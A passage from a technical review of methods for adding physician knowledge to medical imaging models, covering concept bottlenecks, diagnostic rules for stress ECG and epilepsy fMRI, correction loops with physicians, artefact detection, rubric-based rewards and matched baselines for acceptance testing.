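Physicians can't always name everything they use to make a diagnosis. If a list of findings for skin cancer omits the colour of the lesion, the model has to diagnose without it, or g has to encode the colour in another finding's score. Incomplete lists can therefore both lower accuracy and encourage leakage.

One remedy is a route around the findings, so that f also receives information directly from the image:

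ŷ = f(g(x), h(x))

Here h(x) is an unrestricted set of values computed from the image. Koh and colleagues suggested using h(x) when the list of findings is incomplete, but warned that correcting a finding may then have little effect, because h(x) can contain the same finding. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such routes as a direct path for leakage, but notes that some models lose much of their accuracy when they must rely on the findings alone.

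Yang and colleagues' comparison shows that adding a route around the findings can remove their protection against shortcuts. A model with KnoBo's findings plus such a route had the highest average on ordinary X-rays, 74.7%. With the shortcut reversed, it scored 30.6%, about the same as a model without any findings (30.7%). Compared with KnoBo, it scored 1.6 points higher on ordinary images and 28 points lower on the reversed ones. A developer who adds such a route because the list of findings is incomplete should expect to lose the protection, unless a planted-confound test shows otherwise.

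Newer designs are meant to pass more information through the findings. *ShifaMind* (2026), which presents a model that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical text, criticises designs that replace each score with a long row of numbers, because a person can't read them directly. Its model instead gathers the evidence for each finding from the text and weights each part of that evidence by values computed from the whole text. But those values could carry information that isn't in the findings, so the design needs the same leakage tests as any other.

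*Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) links findings in a network and does well on two large chest X-ray collections. The paper acknowledges that generalisation across domains is untested. The model also can't add a finding without retraining or manual changes, so a hospital facing a new disease would have to update it before it could score the new signs.

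## Adding diagnostic rules and physicians' choice of inputs

A concept bottleneck model usually learns from its training cases how much weight to give each finding. Physicians often already have a written rule for this, with thresholds and exceptions, and they know which measurements are worth looking at. A developer can use this knowledge without asking anyone to mark images, but someone has to turn it into a program.

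### From a written criterion to a program

If a coronary artery is narrowed, the heart muscle may get too little blood during exercise. On a stress ECG, this often lowers the ST segment, the stretch of the tracing just after the main spike of each heartbeat. *Identifying Patients With Coronary Artery Disease Using Rest and Exercise Seismocardiography* gives a typical criterion. A tracing is abnormal if the ST segment drops by at least 1 mm and runs level or downwards, or by at least 2 mm and runs upwards. If it was already at least 1 mm low at rest, only a further level or downward drop of 2 mm counts. As a logical statement:

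abnormal = [ r < 1 and ( (s ≤ 0 and d ≥ 1) or (s > 0 and d ≥ 2) ) ] or [ r ≥ 1 and s ≤ 0 and d − r ≥ 2 ]

Here d is the depression during exercise in millimetres, r the depression at rest and s the slope. The program has to measure all three. The criterion leaves the developer to decide where on the segment to measure, how many beats and leads have to agree, and how flat a slope counts as level.

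One way to use the rule is as a penalty in the loss. A sharp threshold treats 0.99 mm and 1.00 mm as opposites, so the developer can replace "d ≥ 1" with a gradual score, such as a = 1/(1 + e^−10(d − 1)). A depression of 0.9 mm then scores 0.27 and one of 1.2 mm scores 0.88. The loss becomes:

loss = classification loss + λ · max(0, a − p)

If a patient has a score of a = 0.88 and the network predicts a disease probability of p = 0.30, the penalty is 0.58λ. The penalty is zero when p is at least a, so the network can still diagnose disease for other reasons. The finished model can be used without the measurement.

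The developer can instead keep the rule as a separate classifier and combine its answer with the network's. A third option is to give the network only the signals that physicians consider informative.

Any of these methods can also pass on the rule's mistakes. *Diagnostic and prognostic comparison of stress electrocardiogram, cardiovascular magnetic resonance* compared physicians' stress-ECG results with angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, in 580 patients. The ECG was inconclusive in 44% of them. When inconclusive results were counted as negative, sensitivity was 68.3% and positive predictive value was 78.4%, so about 54 of the 251 positive results were wrong. A network strongly penalized for disagreeing with the rule would learn to repeat such errors.

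### Five leads at maximum effort

In *Experience with Single Domain Generalization in Real World Medical Imaging Deployments*, Banerjee, Srivathsan and Gupta (2026) report training a vision transformer on stress ECGs to predict whether angiography would find a coronary artery at least 70% blocked. They used 1,000 patients from 2010 for training and another 200 for validation, half of whom had such a blockage. The network did well on 200 further patients from 2010 but failed on 92 Mayo Clinic patients from early 2025, whose diagnoses the clinic had withheld from the developers.

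The researchers then built a new model with two input restrictions chosen by physicians. It used only five of the twelve leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Leads II, III and aVF show the lower wall of the heart, and V5 and V6 show the side. The model also used only the recording at each patient's maximum effort. The researchers also tested versions without one or both restrictions.

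| Model | PPV, 2010 | PPV, 2025 | NPV, 2010 | NPV, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 79.0% | 46.0% | 81.8% | 49.0% |
| New model, 12 leads, all effort levels | 82.3% | 71.5% | 79% | 72.0% |
| New model, 12 leads, maximum effort | 82.4% | 72.0% | 81% | 74.0% |
| New model, 5 leads, all effort levels | 88% | 74.0% | 87% | 73.0% |
| New model, 5 leads, maximum effort | 91.2% | 75.0% | 93% | 76.0% |

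PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values. In 2025, 46% of the patients whom the original transformer flagged had the disease, and so did 51% of those it cleared, so its answers were useless for diagnosis. A change in disease frequency can't explain this, because the overall share of sick patients must have been between those two figures, close to the 50% in the training data.

Banerjee and colleagues blame a change in referral. Before 2012, physicians sent patients to angiography only if they saw ST depression. Afterwards they sent more patients without it, including some whose disease showed only in subtle relationships between leads. The 2010 network had hardly any such patients to learn from.

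This probably explains only part of the failure. Patients with ST depression presumably still went to angiography in 2025, so the network should have kept some accuracy on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* (Choi, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) reviews a stress-ECG model whose results fit the referral explanation better. It also learned from 1,200 tracings at one institution and may come from the same project, although the dates differ. On 91 patients from a later, partly overlapping period, its sensitivity fell from 93.6% to 64.6% while its specificity stayed at 93%. These percentages match 17 missed cases among 48 sick patients and three false alarms among 43 healthy ones. A model that has rarely seen disease without ST depression would likely miss sick patients rather than raise false alarms. The Mayo transformer's positive results also became unreliable, which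 suggests that something else about the recordings had changed.

### What explains the recovery?

Without either restriction, the new model reached a positive predictive value of 71.5%, a gain of 25.5 points. The two restrictions together added another 3.5 points, which is one or two people if about half of the 92 patients tested positive. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that the physicians' choice of inputs caused most of the improvement.

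The restrictions also helped more on familiar patients than on new ones. They raised positive predictive value by about 9 points and negative predictive value by 14 in 2010, compared with 3.5 and 4 points in 2025. The fully restricted model therefore lost more performance over the 15 years than the unrestricted one did (16 points of positive predictive value against 11).

Most of the recovery must come from other differences between the original transformer and the new model, several of which are described in the paper's appendix. Banerjee and colleagues converted the ECG images into signals of 493 time steps, using software that removed the printed text and isolated the tracing by its colour. They left out 65 patients whose converted signal did not match the original image. A different transformer then analysed the signals. If the appearance of the printouts changed between 2010 and 2025,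 a network that read the images could have depended on it, and the conversion would have removed much of that problem. This is the most likely explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because the input format and the network changed together. The appendix is also inconsistent, since another part describes the original transformer as working on signals too.

Training the original network on the cleaned signals, and the new one on five leads picked at random, would have settled much of this. A developer who plans to restrict a model's inputs should run both kinds of control, since cleaning the signals takes no physician's time.

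Restricting inputs can also remove useful information. Going from twelve leads to five reduces the number of pairs from 66 to ten, so the physicians' choice discards most of the relationships between leads that supposedly mattered after 2012. In the researchers' example, an attribution map for men highlighted the ST segment, but one for women highlighted other parts of the heartbeat. Such maps are only suggestive, but keeping only the ST segment might have made the model worse for women, in whom the stress ECG is already less sensitive.

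Physicians can add inputs as well as remove them. *Deep learning analysis of exercise stress electrocardiography* describes a model that receives extra stretches of the tracing recorded near the peak heart rate, along with 14 other measurements from the test.

### Rules that can overrule a network

Banerjee and colleagues' second case uses explicit rules. Surgery can help some people with epilepsy who don't respond to drugs, if doctors can find the seizure onset zone, the part of the brain where seizures start. A functional MRI scan records changes in blood oxygen while the patient rests. Software splits the recording into 100 to 200 components, each a map of brain areas whose signals vary together. Most components show noise or normal brain activity, and only 5% to 10% show the onset zone. An expert normally sorts them by hand.

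The appendix writes the experts' description of an onset zone as a formula:

zone = p₁ and not pₛ and pₐ and [ p_g and ( not p_w or ( p_w and p_v ) ) ]

The component must have one large cluster of activity (p₁), mainly in grey matter (p_g). It may extend into white matter (p_w) only if it also reaches regions with blood vessels (p_v). Its signal over time must reduce to a few brief responses (pₐ) and must not consist of a few steady rhythms (pₛ).

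The program doesn't apply this formula as a strict yes/no test, because real onset zones vary too much. Kamboj, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *The expert's knowledge combined with AI outperforms AI alone*, describe how the method originally worked. Image-processing software measures four features based on the rules, and the program then looks for weights ω that best separate onset zones from normal activity in the training data:

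minimise Σᵢ ( 1 − yᵢ · ω·Fᵢ / ‖Fᵢ‖ )², with the weights adding up to 1

F is the list of measured features, and y is 1 for an onset zone and −1 for normal activity. The confidence score for a new component is ω·F/‖F‖. Physicians choose which features the program measures, and the feature weights in ω are fitted to the hospital's data.

A neural network separately classifies each component as noise or not noise. If the component is classified as not noise, the rules determine whether it is an onset zone or normal activity. If it is classified as noise, it keeps that label unless the rules' score for an onset zone exceeds 0.9. Lowering this threshold identifies more real onset zones but also mislabels more noise as onset zones. Banerjee and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.95 and concluded that choosing it is not straightforward.

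They trained the system at Phoenix Children's Hospital and tested it at the University of North Carolina (UNC), then did the reverse. The hospitals use scanners from different manufacturers, and about a third of the UNC patients were adults. The patient numbers in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Test | Network alone | Rules alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix to UNC, F1 | 78.4% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
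| Zone found, of 31 patients | 20 | 26 | 28 |
| UNC to Phoenix, F1 | 76.1% | 66.6% | 85.6% |
| Zone found, of 52 patients | 32 | 26 | 39 |
| Average F1 | 77.2% | 78.9% | 90.2% |

The combined system found the zone in 67 of 83 patients, while the network alone and the rules alone each found it in 52. This is much better evidence that physician knowledge helps than the stress-ECG case, because the system without the rules did clearly worse at both hospitals. However, the combined system used a convolutional network that only had to recognise noise, while the network tested alone was a transformer that had to sort all three kinds of component. Some of the gain may come from the network's easier task. Replacing the rules with a second network would have tested this.

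The rules' performance also depended on which data were used to weight them. Rules weighted on Phoenix data found the zone in 84% of the UNC patients, but rules weighted on UNC data found it in only half of the Phoenix patients. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the missed zones to variation between patients. A rule can be equally valid at two hospitals and still need different weights or thresholds.

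The reported precision gives little information about false alarms. For every method in the table, the percentages are consistent with exactly three false positives at each hospital, counted by patient. A surgical team would also want to know how many harmless components the system flags in each patient, because someone has to review them.

The correct answers probably favour the rules, because the experts at Phoenix who produced them sorted the components using much the same indicators that the program encodes. Electrodes inside the skull and the results of surgery provide a partly independent check. In the 16 patients who became seizure-free after surgery, Kamboj and colleagues' system agreed with the experts in 15.

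Their experiments at Phoenix also show that it matters how rules are combined. An earlier program, EPIK, from *Automated seizure onset zone locator from resting-state functional MRI in drug-resistant epilepsy* (Banerjee, Kamboj and colleagues, 2023), applied six rules one after another and reached 75% accuracy. A statistical classifier trained on similar expert features reached 50%. The combined system reached 84.6%, although its lead over EPIK could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

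Logistic regression can combine answers without a fixed threshold. *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning* used it to weight cardiologists' judgement together with the outputs of two kinds of model. The combination had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.71 for machine learning and 0.64 for the cardiologists. Regression also uses moderate confidence, whereas the epilepsy system ignores every score below 0.9 once the network's output is "noise".

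### Rules inside the training

In the epilepsy system, the rules act on the output. They don't change what the network learns, so it can still use scanner texture to recognise noise. *DeepEZ*, by Nandakumar, Hsu and colleagues (2023), builds knowledge into the training for the same task. It treats brain regions as points in a graph, adds anatomical regularization and assumes that the onset zone is asymmetric between the two halves of the brain. A simple anatomical penalty has this form:

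penalty = λ · Σ Aᵢⱼ ( pᵢ − pⱼ )²

pᵢ is the predicted probability that region i belongs to the onset zone, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if regions i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. Two connected regions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.64 to the sum, while two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 add 0.01. The penalty therefore favours compact zones over scattered ones.

*DeepEZ* outperformed an existing component-based method and several other networks. But a penalty only discourages violations during training. Kamboj and colleagues report that a graph network, tested on 14 patients apparently from the same group, placed onset zones in both halves of the brain in patients whose epilepsy came from one side. A rule that checks the output could have rejected those answers.

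A network can also contain the logic itself. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds logical layers to a concept bottleneck model. A common way to build an "and" that a network can train is:

and(c) = Πᵢ ( 1 − wᵢ (1 − cᵢ) )

Each cᵢ is the score for a finding, and the weight wᵢ indicates whether the rule requires that finding. If an ulcer scores 0.9 and a crust scores 0.8, and both have a weight of 1, the result is 0.72. A finding with a weight of 0 has no effect. Because the formula is smooth, training can adjust the weights using gradients.

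The model linked ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels to malignant skin disease, as dermatologists do. It also did better than other finding-based models on a collection of skin photographs it had not trained on, which the paper attributes to rules that hold across collections. But the model learned these rules from one collection. If the ulcers in that collection had mostly come from one clinic, the model could have learned an equally simple rule that fails elsewhere. A physician can read the rules and reject a bad one, which is hard to do with ordinary weights.

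KnoBo's sign penalty adds a much simpler rule to the loss. Such rules have an advantage when physicians agree on the direction of an effect but not on its size.

### Vague, conflicting and outdated rules

A rule is only useful if the program can measure what it mentions. *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization* (Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta, 2026) presents GenEval, which grades diabetic eye disease. A detector looks for signs such as small bleeds and fatty deposits and produces up to 14 numbers. GenEval converts this knowledge into text for MedGemma, a medical model with four billion weights that processes images and text.

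Accuracy was 65.0% with all the signs and rose when the researchers removed some of them, reaching 73.2% without neovascularization, the growth of fragile new blood vessels. Neovascularization defines the most severe grade, but the detector failed to recognise it, so a medically correct rule made the model less accurate. The researchers chose which signs to drop by how well images from the other collections matched the training images, so the 73.2% does not measure accuracy at completely unseen hospitals.

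Banerjee and colleagues' paper on the Mayo and epilepsy cases includes the same eye-disease results. After training on one large collection, the system averaged 74.4% accuracy on three others, while the best competing method averaged 62.5%. MedGemma had already learned from a lot of medical text and many images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rules added.

Written rules can also be ambiguous. The eye-disease guidance in that paper describes severe disease as more than 20 haemorrhages "in all quadrants" of the retina. Before a program can apply this rule, someone must specify whether 24 haemorrhages spread over the four quadrants are enough, or whether each quadrant needs more than 20.

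The epilepsy rules contain harder problems. Kamboj and colleagues list dominant frequencies above 6 Hz as a sign of an onset zone, but their scanner took one image every two seconds, which can't capture any frequency above 0.25 Hz. The 6 Hz figure is probably a mistake. They also describe the frequency spectrum of an onset zone as sparse, but their later formula requires that it not be sparse. Neither rule about timing seems to have mattered, since accuracy was still 84.6% when either one was removed. Removing the rule about white matter lowered accuracy to 50%. Removing one rule at a time is an easy way to find out which ones deserve physicians' attention.

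Physicians also revise their diagnostic rules. They have long looked for a raised ST segment to recognise a blocked coronary artery during a heart attack. Choi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an expert used newer criteria for blockage, and sensitivity rose from 41% to 86% while specificity fell only from 94% to 91%. If an outdated rule acts on the model's output, a hospital can replace it in an afternoon, although it should then test the system again. If the rule is in the loss, the developer has to retrain the network. An outdated restriction on inputs can be the hardest to notice, because the model never receives the signal in which a new sign would appear.

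Encoding the rules takes much more work than writing them down. To encode four features, Kamboj and colleagues needed software to cut out brain slices, find clusters of at least 135 pixels, trace the white matter and analyse the signal over time. Banerjee and colleagues report that experts' knowledge is vague and often conflicting, and that developers need to work with the experts from the start to refine it. Mayo physicians who saw the stress-ECG model after the blind test asked whether it could judge the quality of a recording and give a confidence estimate. The model assumes clean recordings, and the blind test had excluded patients with overlapping tracings or missing data.

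## Having physicians correct the model in repeated rounds

A developer can train a model, show physicians its mistakes, train it again with their corrections and repeat the process. Physicians then spend their time on errors the model actually makes, whereas those who mark regions, name findings or write rules in advance have to guess what it will need. However, every round can also introduce new errors.

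### How a round works

The developer trains a model, picks cases for physicians to review and collects their corrections. The developer then retrains the model, using the corrections either as new training data or in an extra term in the loss. Finally, the developer tests the new version on cases that nobody has reviewed to decide whether to keep it and whether to run another round.

To explain a single error, a physician needs the original image, the model's answer and confidence, the correct label and an attribution map. One map rarely exposes a shortcut, because it doesn't show whether the model used a ruler once or always uses rulers. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) also object that reviewing predictions one at a time is slow. They group images for which the model behaves similarly, so a person can judge each group at once.

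The simplest way to pick cases for physicians to review is to choose the errors the network was most confident about. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients from two hospitals, a network that recognises only the hospital is wrong about 200 of them, the patients who don't fit the usual link between hospital and disease. Reviewing them could expose the shortcut. But if every sick patient came from one hospital and every healthy patient from the other, the network would make no errors in training and the physicians would have nothing to review, so the developer also has to show them cases the network got right.

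### Twenty corrected X-rays

Random augmentation can destroy the sign that a diagnosis depends on. CutOut, a common method, blacks out a random square of each training image, and that square may cover the top of the lung, an important place to look for tuberculosis. *IMIL* (Interactive Medical Image Learning; Rao, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) lets physicians decide what to black out.

They trained a network on 530 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, about half from patients with tuberculosis. After 70 of 100 passes through the data, the program selected the 20 training images that the network had misclassified with the highest confidence. A radiology resident saw each image with its map, prediction and correct label, and chose the relevant squares on a four-by-four grid. The program blacked out the other squares, replaced the original image with the edited one and finished the training.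 Three residents each did this for a separate copy of the network, in under 30 minutes. The table gives results on 132 other X-rays from the same collection. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and MixUp blends two images and their labels.

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.4% | 0.832 | 0.200 |
| CutOut | 79.7% | 0.817 | 0.201 |
| CutMix | 81.2% | 0.853 | 0.150 |
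| MixUp | 83.4% | 0.878 | 0.161 |
| IMIL, first resident | 84.6% | 0.857 | 0.179 |
| IMIL, second resident | 83.5% | 0.853 | 0.175 |
| IMIL, third resident | 82.4% | 0.858 | 0.183 |

Corrections from all three residents improved on plain training, but the largest gain in accuracy was five or six more images classified correctly. MixUp, which takes no physician's time, had a higher AUC and better calibration than any of the IMIL networks. The comparison with CutOut doesn't isolate the effect of the residents' judgement, because CutOut hides random squares while IMIL changed 20 hand-picked images late in training. The right control would have been to black out random squares in those same 20 images. Deleting the images would have been another, because a network's confident errors on training images are sometimes due to wrong labels.

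The grid also suits X-rays of sick patients better than those of healthy ones. A resident can point to the shadow that indicates tuberculosis, but no single part of a normal X-ray shows that the patient is healthy. Rao and colleagues told the residents to prioritise one region even where several mattered, so a blacked-out normal image may teach the network to classify a patient as healthy from one clear patch of lung. The study ran only one round and did not test the networks at another hospital.

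### Refining attention maps

Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues (2024), in *DWARF*, correct the model's attention map directly. Their model already links X-rays to medical text. For each disease they add a small component that turns the model's attention into an outline, and the loss compares this with an expert's outline. The comparison uses the Dice score, which measures overlap, with an additional charge for marking healthy tissue. Leaving out a small smoothing constant, it is:

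score = 2 · overlap / ( predicted area + true area + (w − 1) · false area )

Suppose the predicted and true areas are 100 pixels each and share 50. With w = 1 the score is 0.50. With w = 3, the 50 falsely marked pixels lower it to 0.33.

DWARF is trained on one disease at a time, in a repeating cycle. On three public X-ray collections, it had AUCs of 0.819, 0.849 and 0.800, compared with 0.809, 0.836 and 0.785 for a model trained on outlines without the separate components. Two clinicians compared the models' maps for 20 X-rays without knowing which model had made them. One preferred DWARF's maps in 15 cases and the other in 18.

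Those clinicians did not correct anything, however. The outlines came with the public collections, and the clinicians' preferences were not used in training. A preference for DWARF's maps is also unsurprising, because the clinicians compared DWARF with the original model, which had never trained on outlines. One of the study's experiments gives a reason not to rely on such preferences, since a higher Dice score did not come with a higher AUC. When software drew the training outlines for seven findings, the best Dice score was 0.37, against 0.19 for the comparison model, but the AUC was slightly lower (0.847 against 0.852). Luo and colleagues note that transfer to new data is untested.

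### Finding artefacts and training against them

Reveal to Revise starts from artefacts instead of individual errors. Software groups training images by the internal features that most affected the model's answer, or collects the images in which one such feature mattered most. A person looks at an unusual group and names the artefact its images share, such as a ruler. The software then learns to find that artefact in other images, and the developer retrains the model with a penalty for using the artefact.

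To find more examples, the program compares the network's internal values for images with and without the artefact and calculates the direction that separates them. The score for a new image is:

s = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of internal values and h is the direction. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and repeat the calculation. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found pacemakers on chest X-rays this way with an AUC of up to 0.98. Some high-scoring images labelled as free of an artefact did contain it. Performance depends on the choice of layer, and an early layer of one network gave an AUC of only 0.70.

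The method can find shortcuts that few people would guess. In a set of children's hand X-rays, every hand had been scaled to about the same size, so the lead letter "L" that marks the left side looked larger beside a younger child's hand. The network had used the letter's size to estimate bone age. Examining single features revealed this, but grouping the images did not, so a developer should try both.

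Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues ran three rounds of correction on a network that classifies skin photographs. They penalised reliance on pen marks first, then on the coloured plasters that Rieger and colleagues had also worked on, then on rulers. To measure the effect, they pasted each artefact into test images. The table gives the share of attribution that fell on each artefact, and F1 with and without the pasted artefact.

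| Corrected so far | On pen marks | On plasters | On rulers | F1, plaster pasted in | F1, ruler pasted in | F1, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 73.9% |
| Pen marks | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 61.0% | 60.7% | 73.8% |
| And plasters | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 73.9% |
| And rulers | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 64.0% | 74.0% |

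The rounds did not reduce performance on the original images, but they recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to a pasted plaster or ruler. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable because a pasted ruler can cover the lesion. The researchers also retrained only the network's last layers, which limits how much its behavior can change. The gains were larger when the shortcut was an artificial caption. A penalty adapted from "right for the right reasons" raised one network's F1 on captioned images from 39.0% to 70.4% but lowered it on the originals from 82.1% to 79.1%. Another network's F1 on captioned images rose from 7.7% to only 39.2%.

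*S²COPE* (2026) tested a model on images of cancers with a patch beside them, which Rieger and colleagues' study lacked. Its program described artefacts in skin photographs in words, such as "orange circular marker", without being told what to look for. The developers removed images with such artefacts from the training data and retrained the last step of the model. They then inserted a patch into images of cancers that the model had classified correctly. The patch made the model misclassify 74.9% of these images before the filtering and 59.9% after it. This is an improvement, but the model is still unusable because a patch makes it miss three in five of these cancers.

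The search for artefacts also works on large models that answer questions about images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one of the main features a model used to call chest X-rays abnormal was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and ECG leads. A physician is needed here because wires belong in the image and do indicate that someone thought the patient was ill. Artefact labels made for one model can also be used to examine others, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) did with Pahde's labels for plasters and rulers.

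### Preferences and rubrics as rewards

A written answer to a medical question has no single correct label, so physicians can instead choose the better of two answers or write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. In reinforcement learning with a rubric, the model writes several answers to each question, and a second language model, the judge, scores them against the rubric. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

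In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians verified 7,034 preference examples and refined rubrics drafted by a language model. The resulting model scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and did better than DeepSeek-R1 and o3.

Writing criteria for every question is expensive. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, therefore condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks with health data into 29 reusable ones. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts revised the groups. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and the reward is their average:

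reward = (1/n) · Σ s

For each of the n selected criteria, s is +1 if the answer does something desirable, −1 if it does something undesirable and 0 otherwise. Using selected criteria instead of all 29 raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights on held-out health-data questions from 0.279 to 0.416.

Many systems involve physicians less or not at all. *Rubrics as Rewards*, an early study of the approach, had language models write the criteria from reference answers, and *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps only criteria that three language models propose independently. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, 2025) rewards a chest X-ray model for agreeing with existing reports and bounding boxes. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) uses no preference labels and instead treats a random report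 from the same dataset as the worse answer. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* involves radiologists more, having them dictate their hypotheses and doubts as they read X-rays.

Training on a rubric can also make a model worse. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital at once. An answer that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9, while one that includes it and meets five others scores 0.6. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on summed criteria raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of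 which was not to bury the referral in text.

To fix this, the study divides the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. It also names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. This raised the two scores to 35.0 and 36.8, but the second was still well below its starting value. Checking the reward before training takes less work. In 300 answers, adding the name of a medical item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Errors can also come from the judge, since *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges give high scores for information that the answer doesn't contain.

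These studies mainly measured the quality of answers. Health-SCORE came closest to testing a distribution shift, because its models were also tested on HealthBench-Hard and on CSEDB, a Chinese collection translated into English, where they did better than models trained with other general rewards. But those tests used new written questions, scored by a language model, and provide little evidence of whether a model would read X-rays from a new scanner correctly. Scoring the text with a rubric also doesn't show whether the model used the image, which Gurram and colleagues tested by painting lesions out. Among the image studies, Reveal to Revise and *S²COPE* tested altered inputs, but only with the artefacts targeted for correction. None of the studies showed that repeated correction by physicians helps an image model with patients from a new hospital.

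### How corrections go wrong

Physicians may approve an explanation map because it looks right, for example because it covers the lungs, but a network can learn to produce such maps while still using the background. In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, a review of systems that outline organs and lesions, Zhu (2026) warns that a plausible outline can anchor a reader's judgement and recommends testing whether readers recover from deliberately imperfect suggestions. A developer can run a similar test by including maps from a model known to use a shortcut and counting how many of them the physicians approve.

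Experts also disagree, and a training program can't distinguish a mistake from a preference or an ambiguous case. Rao and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate network for each resident, but left open whether several radiologists' corrections can be combined. Zhu proposes applying a correction to everyone's version of the model only if several readers make it independently in comparable cases. If one reader makes it repeatedly and others don't, it would apply only to that reader's version. A correction made once would be discarded after the case, and if readers consistently disagree, the system would send similar cases to a person. The rule would slow learning in a small hospital, and it would keep a lone specialist's correction out of other readers' versions even when the specialist is right.

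Repeated review can also make the model fit the reviewed cases too closely. Rao and colleagues warn that too many blacked-out images could corrupt the training data and make it unlike real X-rays. If the developer also looks at test errors after each round and asks physicians to correct similar cases, the test score will rise even if the model has improved only on such cases. The developer therefore needs fresh test cases for each round, or at least a final set that nobody looks at until the rounds are over.

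Finally, a correction can break something that worked. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues kept the penalties from earlier rounds in the loss so that the network would not relearn old artefacts, but attribution to pen marks still rose from 12.8% to 14.6% in the third round. Removing an artefact's direction from the network's internal values can do more damage, because real signs of disease may lie partly along the same direction. In the 2025 experiments, a network that detects disease in images of the digestive tract was 83% accurate on clean images when the program removed the timestamp direction for every image, and 97% accurate when the program removed it only for images that seemed to contain a timestamp.

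### Reversible updates

Zhu argues that updates should above all be easy to undo. A single correction may be wrong, and its effect can spread far beyond what the physician corrected. The model's confidence is a poor safeguard because it is least reliable on the unusual cases that prompt corrections. The system should therefore save its state before every update and use a separate monitor to determine whether to keep the result. The monitor stays fixed, so it never learns from the correction being evaluated.

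Part of Zhu's proposal is a penalty for getting worse on a protected set of cases:

penalty = λ · max( 0, L_new − L_original − ε )

L is the average loss on the protected cases and ε is the tolerated increase. If the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.34 and the tolerance is 0.02, the penalty is 0.02λ. Comparing every version with the original, not just the previous one, prevents small increases in loss from adding up unnoticed. Zhu also wants developers to report how often the system undoes an update. If it never does, either every update was good or the monitor doesn't work.

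The review contains no new data, and its proposals concern outlining rather than diagnosis. But its main idea is easy to apply to diagnosis, since a hospital can keep the previous version of a model and return to it if the new one does worse on protected cases. The hospital would also have to keep the original training images, which IMIL's procedure replaces.

Zhu's argument also suggests that the system should stop asking for corrections and pass the case to a physician when no permitted correction would produce an acceptable result. A click or a short correction contains little information, while a new scanner can change the network's internal values for every image. A correction can help select among answers the model already rates as plausible, but it can't supply enough to adapt the model to the scanner. Zhu proposes training a separate estimator to recognise cases that no permitted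 correction can fix, and says the whole approach fails if that estimator does no better than chance at new hospitals.

A physician can also correct one patient's findings without changing the model, as with the concept bottleneck models described earlier. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated this by replacing every wrong finding with the true one and leaving the step that computes the diagnosis unchanged. AUC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. Real gains would probably be smaller, because a physician would not always know which findings were wrong. But a mistaken correction would affect only that patient, with no model update to undo.

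## Checking that the gain is real before and during clinical use

A developer who adds physician knowledge to a model usually changes other things too. The new version may have more trained layers, more training images or better-tuned settings, and any of these can raise accuracy on its own. An acceptance test has to separate the effect of the knowledge from the effects of these other changes, and include enough patients to rule out chance. A hospital then has to repeat parts of the test for as long as it uses the model, because its scanners and the model's software will change.

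### A matched baseline

The baseline should have the same architecture and starting weights as the new model. The developer should train the same layers in both models, use the same number of images, and try the same number of settings. GazeRIB fell short of this by retraining fewer layers in its baseline than in its gaze models. If the new model trains on masked copies of each X-ray, the baseline should train on as many ordinary augmented copies.

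*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) shows how much a careful baseline matters. The authors trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar data. Each of their seven datasets contained several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects, and they tested every network on a domain it had not trained on. With a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, plain training beat the best published averages on four common datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. When the other methods were given the same network, augmentation and tuning, none beat plain training by more than one point on average.

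### A control with scrambled knowledge

Even with a matched baseline, a gain may come from the training procedure instead of the knowledge. A penalty on attribution maps, for example, also makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. The developer can measure this effect by training a third model in exactly the same way on deliberately wrong knowledge:

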